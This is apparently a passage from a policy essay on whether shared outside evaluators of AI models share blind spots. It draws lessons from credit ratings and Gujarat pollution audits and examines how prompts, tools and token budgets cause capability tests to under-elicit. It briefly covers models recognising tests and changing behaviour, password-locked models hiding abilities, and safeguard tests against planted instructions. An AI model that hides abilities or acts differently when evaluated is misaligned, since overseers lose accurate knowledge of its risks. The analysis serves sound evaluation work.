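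Knight and Leveson also had advantages that AI evaluators lack. They had a trusted program to supply the right answers and could repeat the test a million times. Their interceptor programs also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them, whereas a language model may have evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and may change its behaviour as a result. Even in software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, no experiment can justify assuming independence when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low, as in aircraft control.

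### Mortgage ratings before 2008

The students had no incentive to err in any particular direction, but credit rating agencies had an incentive to be generous, because the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies also relied on similar statistical models. Both the incentive and the similarity of the models contributed to the failure of mortgage-related ratings in 2007 and 2008, and separating their effects takes some care.

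Banks built these securities from pools of loans. They sold several classes of claim on each pool, called tranches, and the junior tranches absorbed losses first. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give the example of two bonds that each have a 10 per cent chance of default. A junior tranche loses its money if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche only if both do. The senior tranche has a 1 per cent chance of failing if defaults are independent, but a 10 per cent chance if the bonds always default together. Rating agencies could ignore this correlation when they rated single companies' bonds, but they had to estimate it to rate a senior tranche.

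Banks then pooled tranches and divided the new pool into tranches again, which made the ratings far more sensitive to error. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. They combined the middle tranches from all 40 pools and divided them into tranches again. The middle tranche of this second-round security earned AAA, the highest rating. But if the bonds' true chance of default was 7.5 per cent, it deserved only a BBB-level rating, and at 10 per cent it lost half its expected payoff. If the correlation between defaults within each pool was 0.6 rather than the assumed 0.2, the expected payoff fell by a quarter.

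The three main rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, all offered rating software based on versions of the same model of how defaults coincide. None had much historical data, because large-scale lending to borrowers with poor credit was recent. When house prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, and mortgages from the same years and regions defaulted together.

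*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined the securities that did worst, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) built from other asset-backed securities. Housing loans made up about 70 per cent of their assets, and most of the rest were other CDOs that were also exposed to housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. By February 2009 financial institutions had written off about $218 billion on CDOs of this type.

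The agencies' dependence on issuers is an alternative explanation for the bad ratings. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating structured products, and an agency with stricter criteria than its rivals risked losing that business. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs that issuers had shopped around for the most generous agency. If so, tranches with only one rating should have done worse than the rest, since their issuers might have passed over less favourable agencies. In data on about 30,000 tranches, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those with three, after adjusting for the year and type of security. Without the adjustment, the pattern reverses, with 13 per cent of tranches with one rating downgraded, compared with 22 per cent of those with three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that the most complex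 securities needed more ratings and were also the hardest to rate. That is plausible, but the evidence for shopping then depends on how well the adjustment worked.

Shopping for a single rating cannot explain most of the failure. About 86 per cent of the tranches had two or three ratings, and those with one accounted for only 238 of the 4,938 downgraded tranches. The agencies' ratings were also nearly identical, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. Accurate agencies would also agree, but these agencies agreed about a great many securities that they soon had to downgrade, so a second or third rating had given investors much less protection than its price and prestige suggested. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that a main cause was overreliance on models that underestimated how much an economic shock would make defaults happen together, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

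Issuers' payments could also have distorted ratings when several agencies rated the same tranche. A bank that could threaten to drop one of two agencies had leverage over both, and competition for business may have pushed every agency towards a lenient model, in which case the incentive would have created the shared blind spot. The best evidence that incentives themselves mattered comes from inside one agency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, who compared the judgements of the agency's internal surveillance team with those of the team that dealt with the business. The surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. The agency had better judgement available than its ratings reflected, so a faulty industry-wide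 model cannot fully explain the failure. The evidence supports both causes but doesn't show how much each contributed.

Like the banks, AI developers have some choice over who examines their product and on what terms. UK AISI and CAISI do not depend on developers' fees, which removes the most direct pressure, but UK AISI still needs developers' cooperation because its testing is voluntary. A commercial contractor that wants repeat business is in a position closer to Moody's.

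Developers are less able to adapt their product to the test than banks were, since a bank could rearrange a security until it qualified for AAA under a known rating model. Developers cannot adjust an AI model's hidden abilities so precisely, but they can influence the result by choosing easy tests or making little effort to elicit those abilities.

Defaults eventually proved thousands of credit ratings wrong, but an inability claim may go unchallenged for years because nobody capable has tried the relevant attack. AI evaluators have an easier task than the rating agencies in one respect. The agencies had to forecast an economic slump, while a dangerous capability is already present in the model when testing begins, so a better test could find it before anyone is harmed.

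### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Before the trial by Duflo and colleagues, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

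For two years, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

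Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The readings for airborne particles were especially suspicious.

| Particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old system | 73% | 19% |
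| Factories under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors found 7 per cent of factories above the particle limit, while back-checkers found 59 per cent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants, though a remaining cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that some continued. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

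The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so better information reduced pollution where a penalty was likely.

The old system shows how separate evaluators can share an error without sharing staff or a method. In the first year, 33 auditing firms worked under it. Their reports were wrong in the same direction because factories hired and paid their own auditors, which made each firm depend on its clients' goodwill. Hiring more firms on the same terms would not have helped, and the trial instead changed that arrangement.

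Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depended on each other. Without checks, for instance, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

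The trial is good evidence that a common pool of auditors can be more truthful than auditors chosen by the factories, but it is not evidence for using a single evaluator. The pool contained 18 firms in the first year and 27 in the second, each responsible for some of the factories. The factories shared a rule for assigning, paying and checking auditors rather than a single auditor.

The trial also could not have exposed a flaw shared by both sets of measurements. Back-checkers looked for the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment as the auditors. This was the right design for catching dishonest auditors, because a large difference between the two readings was hard to explain innocently. But if the standard equipment had underestimated a pollutant, both would have reported figures that were too low.

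This limits what AI evaluation can learn from the Gujarat audits. Having a second evaluator repeat a random share of tests unannounced would expose an evaluator that skipped tests or skewed its results to please a developer, but not weak elicitation if both used the same prompts and tools. A second evaluator with different methods might expose weak elicitation, but disagreements would then be harder to interpret, since either evaluator could be better at finding the capability.

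Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories time to prepare, so surprise back-checks were a sensible remedy. Surprise is harder to achieve with a language model, which may recognise an unannounced test from its contents.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be the riskiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Auditors there earned more when their readings agreed with the back-checker's, which worked because both could measure the same pollution in a standard way. An AI evaluator paid on that basis would lose money for discovering a capability that the checker had missed.

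## The public record: which evaluators test which developers

Nobody keeps a register of which outside evaluators have tested which AI models, whereas an investor before 2008 could look up which agencies had rated a mortgage security. Evaluators' names appear in system cards, company announcements and the evaluators' own reports, and each developer decides how much of a tester's work to describe. The table below collects the names for Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly for models released in 2026. It is incomplete because developers don't have to name everyone who tests their models, so a dash doesn't mean that the evaluator and the developer have never worked together.

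| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity; alignment (Mythos 5.2) | Cybersecurity; how easily overseers can monitor Astra |
| CAISI | Testing agreement signed in 2024 | Testing agreement signed in 2024 |
| METR | Automated AI research; embedded in the company | Embedded in the company |
| SecureBio | Biology | Biology |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Biology (develops tests) | Biology (develops tests) |
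| Gray Swan | Resistance to misuse | Resistance to hidden instructions |
| Deloitte, Signature Science | Biology (helped develop tests) | — |
| Frontier Design Group | Biology (planning exercise) | — |
| Accenture | Named as an evaluator in October 2026 | — |
| Irregular | — | Cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Alignment (Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, in 2025) | Embedded in the company |
| Transluce, Goodfire | — | Embedded in the company |

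At least seven of these evaluators have examined both companies' models, developed tests for both, or agreed to test for both. At least two have also tested for a third developer, Google, which listed UK AISI and Apollo Research among the outside testers of Gemini 3 in November 2025.

Most evaluators work in a single field, so far fewer are available to test any one claim than the table suggests. METR is almost the only evaluator available for claims about automated research. Biology has the most evaluators, but SecureBio or Dyno, both of which also supply OpenAI, contributed to every automated test that Anthropic used to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help make biological weapons.

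Some of the shared testers measure safeguards rather than capabilities. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1, the publicly available version of Anthropic's September model, and worked with OpenAI to test whether Astra would obey hostile instructions planted in outside material. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs each sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,000 requests without finding a general way around its safeguards. These tests are not evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, but they become important once a developer stops claiming that it does. A developer that no longer depends on the same capability testers as its rivals may therefore come to depend on the same safeguard testers.

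### Organisations, tests, software and thresholds

A name that appears in both columns shows only that the two companies deal with the same organisation. They may also share test questions, the software that runs the tests, or an idea of which abilities would be dangerous. Companies may share some of these without the others, and a fault would spread differently through each.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best documented shared evaluator. It has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These include cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack in many steps. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the institute found a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's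 GPT-5.5. The newer version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The institute later ran range tests on Anthropic's Opus 5 as well.

Using one team for both companies makes the results easier to compare than if each company had hired its own tester, but weak prompting or a staff shortage could affect both companies' results. Because the testing is voluntary, a developer can also withhold a model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so with Mythos 5.1 before its release.

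SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that both companies use. Its questions are multiple-choice and include images. Developers can run the test without involving either organisation and compare the score with the same human baseline. Anthropic treats any score at or above that baseline as notable.

Mistakes in the answer key would make both companies' scores wrong. But both models scored more than twice the baseline, so neither a few bad questions nor the shift of a few points that Anthropic saw when it updated its version of the test would change the conclusion. Even a serious flaw would not undermine an inability claim, because both companies have already stopped claiming that their models can't help novices. The most cited shared test therefore has little bearing on the inability claims they still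 make. Dyno's viral-shell prediction tasks get less attention, but both companies still use them to argue that their models fall short of designing novel weapons.

Counting organisations can make evidence look more varied than it is. Anthropic worked with three organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, to develop its two long virology tasks, in which a model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these tasks, against a cut-off of 0.80.

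Evaluators with different staff and different tasks can still depend on the same software. In 2024 UK AISI published Inspect, an open-source framework that gives a model its task and tools, runs its commands in an isolated environment and scores the result. METR had built its own system, Vivaria, but switched to Inspect in early 2026 for measuring how long a task models can complete. A fault in Inspect, such as a time limit that cut off slow commands, could make a model look weaker to both evaluators. But open code with many users is easier to check than code only one evaluator can see, so two private frameworks would not necessarily be safer.

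Methods of analysis spread in a similar way. Anthropic tracks its models' progress with a single score adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI built to combine the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic uses its own results, so a mistake in Epoch's data would not affect Anthropic's score, but a flaw in the method of combining benchmarks could.

Developers can also share a threat model, an account of who would cause the harm and what stands in the way. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical level in biology are worded differently, but both companies reserve their most severe level for novel weapons and look for abilities that only experts have now. Suppose a team of ordinary biologists could do comparable damage by making many small improvements to a known agent. Separate organisations using different questions and software could then all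 report correctly that a model falls short of a leading expert, and the conclusion that it can't cause harm on that scale would still be false.

Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI also use different standards for AI research. Anthropic's threshold requires a model that could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of progress. OpenAI gave up its claim about self-improvement for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while Anthropic kept its claim about automated research for Mythos 5.2. Because their standards differ, the two companies did not necessarily disagree about how capable such models are.

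### How separate the evidence is for each surviving claim

The evidence for three of the surviving inability claims is public enough to sort by where it came from.

| Claim | Outside sources | Shared with the other developer | The developer's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: below CB-2 | Expert panels, Frontier Design Group, Dyno | Dyno; similar threat model | Runs the automated tests, adds its own staff to the panels, makes the judgement |
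| Anthropic: below the threshold for automated research | METR | METR | Daily use of the model, internal tests and measures of progress |
| OpenAI: below Critical in biology | Dyno, 14 surveyed experts | Dyno; similar threat model | Runs the four prediction tasks, sets the cut-offs, makes the judgement |

The CB-2 claim has the most varied support. Panels of outside experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help, Frontier Design Group ran the crop-disease exercise, and Dyno provided two prediction tasks. One of Dyno's tasks has a baseline of 57 people recruited from the leading edge of machine learning for biology. These sources are organisationally separate. They also use different methods, which is the kind of variety Littlewood and Miller's theory favours.

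The panels and the exercise mostly used the same early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, so they are less independent than they appear. Anthropic noticed that this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. It also suspects that some weaknesses the reviewers reported, including a lack of novel ideas and a habit of presenting guesses as figures, may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. Anthropic gives much the same weaknesses as its reasons for keeping the model below CB-2. It looked for them in the finished model, found similar ones, and kept its conclusion with modestly less confidence. This check makes a large error unlikely, but the panels and the exercise could still both have underrated the model because Anthropic gave them the same version. Dyno's tasks, which Anthropic ran on the finished model, would have avoided that error.

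The outside evidence for chemistry is much thinner. Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, while a third gave it 0. This spread suggests that the result depends heavily on who is on the panel or how they use the model. The biologists who had also evaluated the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one equal or lower. Keeping the same reviewers makes successive models easier to compare, but it also means that the same group's habits and expectations influence successive safety cases.

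When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called its decision on CB-2 much less clear than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, the company reported two new planning exercises, in which no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants nevertheless thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed the decision. This is also a problem for outside evaluators, because their results cannot easily contradict a claim with no stated cut-off.

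The claim about automated research depends most on the developer's own evidence. Anthropic gives the most weight to its staff's experience of using the model every day. It also runs CoBench, an internal test in which the model is given the company's code, logs and messages from an earlier date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Because CoBench is made of confidential material, no rival can use it, so a flaw in it could not affect several companies' claims. The confidentiality also means that few people outside Anthropic can check the test.

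METR was the outside source for this claim in September, and Anthropic said the findings were consistent with its own assessment. But METR based its work mainly on what Anthropic provided, which included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also used a source it could not disclose. Its own testing consisted of three tasks, run over ten business days. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but worse than experts at open-ended research and evaluating arguments, the two tasks that needed the most judgement. METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold.

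Agreement between Anthropic and METR was therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem. If Anthropic's benchmark scores understated the model's capabilities, both assessments would have been too low, just as the shared specification in Littlewood and Wright's example could undermine two lines of evidence at once. METR's three tasks provided some independent support, and the weakness they exposed matched what the Anthropic employee had described. The match is reassuring if METR would have interpreted the results the same way without the interview, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have.

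Dyno and the surveyed experts helped prepare the tests behind OpenAI's claim about biology, but OpenAI ran the tests and interpreted the scores itself. If Dyno's task proved faulty, the three remaining tasks would still support the claim. But all four test the model's predictions, so they would all be uninformative if predicting biological effects turned out to have little to do with designing a pathogen. Anthropic would still have its expert panels in that case, so its claim is less vulnerable to this failure.

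OpenAI's other surviving claim is that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls below High in AI self-improvement. METR works inside both companies and is the obvious candidate for a shared source on this subject, but the fact that it works at OpenAI is not evidence that it tested this claim.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies began to give some evaluators much closer access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had received access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.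 SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate for the company, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four embedded assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine what happens inside a model. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

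METR is the only evaluator in both arrangements. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of how such terms work in practice. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

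The right to disclose redactions lets readers learn how much of the argument is hidden. But they can't examine the hidden part, and a second evaluator without the same access can't repeat the work. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation, so the claim depends more on METR's judgement, which is also harder to check.

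Closer access has already made METR less dependent on Anthropic's account. In September METR had worked mainly from material that Anthropic selected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with little information of its own would have found it much harder to reach a different conclusion from the developer's.

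The confidentiality terms may also limit one benefit of a shared evaluator, which can in theory become more accurate by seeing every developer's models. For instance, METR's staff could learn at Anthropic that a certain way of setting up agents brings out abilities that ordinary tests miss. If Anthropic regards the technique as a trade secret, METR may not be free to use it at OpenAI. The two companies' tests would still share the same evaluator's habits and assumptions, but each company would benefit less from what the evaluator learned at the other. How often this happens will depend on whether the companies let evaluators reuse general lessons about testing.

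Evaluators can be more financially independent when several developers share them. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. A commercial evaluator with one large client will struggle to avoid such dependence, while one with several clients can more easily withstand losing any one of them. Having many clients is not enough to ensure independence, though. The rating agencies had many and still competed to please them. They also depended on issuers as a group, and an evaluator whose only possible clients are a handful of AI developers is in a similar position.

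### What laws and pledges require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already encourage outside evaluation. Anthropic lists both among the regimes its compliance framework covers, and it uses outside evaluators under that framework.

The California law, passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

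The European code requires more. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A developer can do without outside evaluators only if its model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early enough and still cannot find anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

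That exception is sensible for a single developer, since a company shouldn't have to hire an incompetent evaluator, but it is more troubling when several developers use the same few evaluators. If METR or SecureBio had no staff to spare, several companies could lack a suitable tester in the same month, and each could properly rely on the exception. The main safeguard would then be the rule about allowing for uncertainty.

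Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Neither this pledge nor the two sets of rules requires rival developers to use different evaluators, or evaluators with different methods.

Such requirements probably concentrate the work at first. Demand can rise as soon as a rule takes effect, while an evaluator needs years to recruit experts, build tests and earn enough trust to see confidential models. Developers in a hurry will tend to choose a body that another developer has already approved. Over time, steady demand should bring in new evaluators, and the arrival of Accenture and the talks with Hugging Face suggest that this has begun. New organisations would add less variety if they all started by running the Virology Capabilities Test on Inspect. EconoTimes reported that Irene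 Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests make it easier to catch careless or dishonest work, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, but if the industry relies on only a few approved tests, evaluations of different developers' models will miss the same things.

### Why shared names are a poor measure of shared errors

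Counting the names that appear in both columns of the evaluator table would overstate dependence in some cases and understate it in others.

The same evaluator's name can refer to separate pieces of work. UK AISI studied how easily overseers could monitor Astra, whereas its tests of Opus 5 concerned cyberattacks, and an error in one would not obviously carry over to the other. Even within a single field, the name gives little idea of how thoroughly the evaluator could examine a model. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and information about its safeguards, according to Ticong. A table of evaluators and developers would list that work the same way as a short test of a finished model.

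Evaluators with different names can also make the same mistake, for reasons nobody could detect from a list of organisations. The expert panels and Frontier Design Group had nothing obvious in common except the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic supplied. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that some shared mistakes are likely even without a common supplier, because capabilities that are hard for one tester to find tend to be hard for others.

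Close study of system cards can establish whether a company has described a test well enough for someone else to repeat it, but even a perfectly described test can miss the capability it is meant to detect. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was and did not try to evaluate the models.

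The documents mostly lack detail about individual failures. Mythos 5.1 got about 42 per cent of the virology questions wrong and Astra about 44 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on roughly 18 per cent of the questions, but the published averages are consistent with any figure from zero to 42 per cent. The same applies to evaluators, where the stakes are higher. Two evaluators that each miss one capability in five might always miss the same ones or never do so. Developers don't publish even the separate miss rates, because nobody knows them.

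## Experiments on how much common test methods miss

Researchers can learn part of what a test misses by changing one feature of it and running it again. If the model scores higher the second time, the first version missed at least the difference, and both versions may have missed more.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and picking the best of several answers. It converted each gain into the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) described experiments that trained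 models to hide certain abilities and then tried to recover those abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully restored an ability, although concealment that arises in some other way may be harder to undo.

Evaluators have since begun to standardise elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models or tasks. The institute's checklist for its researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. UK AISI also wants other evaluators to adopt common practices. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has issued guidance for outside evaluators that covers elicitation and builds on a document from NIST, the US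 standards agency. A good checklist probably helps the weakest evaluators most, but evaluators who follow the same checklist will tend to omit the same steps.

### Version, prompts and tools

An evaluator first has to choose which version of the model to test. The public version is the easiest to get, but its safeguards can hide ability, as outside testers of Anthropic's Fable 5 found. When a safeguard flagged a question sent through Anthropic's programming interface, the model refused to answer. In Claude Code, the company's coding tool, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who didn't search the log would have attributed the older model's answers to Fable 5. Testers could count a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for judging what customers will get but not what the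 model can do.

Helpful-only versions avoid most refusals, but the one for Mythos 5.1 still refused some requests. Anthropic had seen the same in Mythos 5 and doesn't think it significantly affected its conclusions. That is plausible for a test made up of separate questions, since a model that refuses 3 per cent of them loses at most 3 percentage points. Refusals can have a larger effect on long tasks. If a model has a 3 per cent chance of refusing at each of ten steps, and one refusal ends the attempt, refusals alone will make it fail 26 per cent of the time.

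Evaluators often give every model the same prompts, which makes scores comparable but favours models that suit those prompts. For one test of covert sabotage, Anthropic instead searched automatically for effective prompts, tried all of them on every model and reported each model's highest score. When people write the prompts, the results also depend on what those people know. Anthropic's in-house science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1's help, and found they needed their expertise to ask questions that drew out useful answers. If every developer recruits testers who know less than a serious attacker would, every developer will underestimate how much its model could help that attacker.

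The evaluator also has to provide tools and agent software, often called a scaffold, which lets the model run commands and work through a long task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed in a better set-up. It also cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. An evaluator that uses weak software could therefore underestimate a model by more than the difference between one version and the next.

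Some evaluators deliberately use simple software. UK AISI uses a basic scaffold and a low computing budget to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It acknowledges that both choices artificially lower success rates, but the choices let it compare models over time. Without the budget limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't estimate this length.

A change in an evaluator's tools can also affect every model it tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that UK AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests by default but has since stopped. Models tested under the new rule can't look up documentation or download software, so some may appear weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. The change makes testing safer, but an evaluator would need to supply the missing material offline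 to keep the results comparable.

Other tool problems affect only one developer. According to a system card passage quoted by Mowshowitz, teams in the biology planning exercises for Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems that came from particular Anthropic products and tool use, not necessarily from the model's own limits. The exercises may therefore have understated how much the model could help a team with better software.

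A test environment can also stop a model before it reaches the skill being tested. UK AISI's Cooling Tower range is supposed to test attacks on industrial equipment, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. UK AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at industrial attacks. If several developers' models got stuck at the same point, their shared failure would be no better evidence of that weakness.

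### Computing budget

The best experiments on under-elicitation concern how long evaluators let a model work. Models process text in small units called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use on each task. Until late 2025, these limits seemed to do little harm, because many models soon lost track of the task and made no further progress.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and Irregular tested that assumption in March 2026 by rerunning some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns, and both used software that helped the models keep track of earlier work. They compared models released in November 2025 with older ones. All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made good use of budgets 10 to 50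 times as large as typical evaluations allow. About 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later extended the work to other fields. The institute's researchers also wrote *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on two simulated networks, one with a 32-step attack on a company and the other with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The table combines the main results.

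| Test | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks: length that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to about 14 |
| The same measure for one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Simulated network attacks | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59%, with no plateau |
| Software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Gain of about 25% |
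| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million | Gain of about 22% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

The hours in the table measure how long a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model took. UK AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. This pattern held across 78 of the institute's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, although individual tasks varied a great deal.

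A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, whichever developer's model is being tested. One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Three evaluators that each capped their tests at 10 million tokens would all have reported failure on that range, even if they had nothing else in common.

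The error is also largest for the newest models, which gain most from a larger token budget. Over the past year, the length of task that the best models could complete grew about 60 per cent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator that kept its old budget would underestimate both the latest model's capabilities and the speed of progress. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens but might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

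A single attempt is affordable even with a larger budget. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average under the 50-million limit, and none cost more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800. But success rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. Evaluators eventually have to stop without knowing whether the model would have succeeded with a larger budget.

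Some evidence suggests that the gains run out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among the models of every release period it examined. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of a stronger model's compute needs about 25 times as much compute at the time of use to match it. UK AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks. UK AISI thinks extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and least when feedback is weak or absent.

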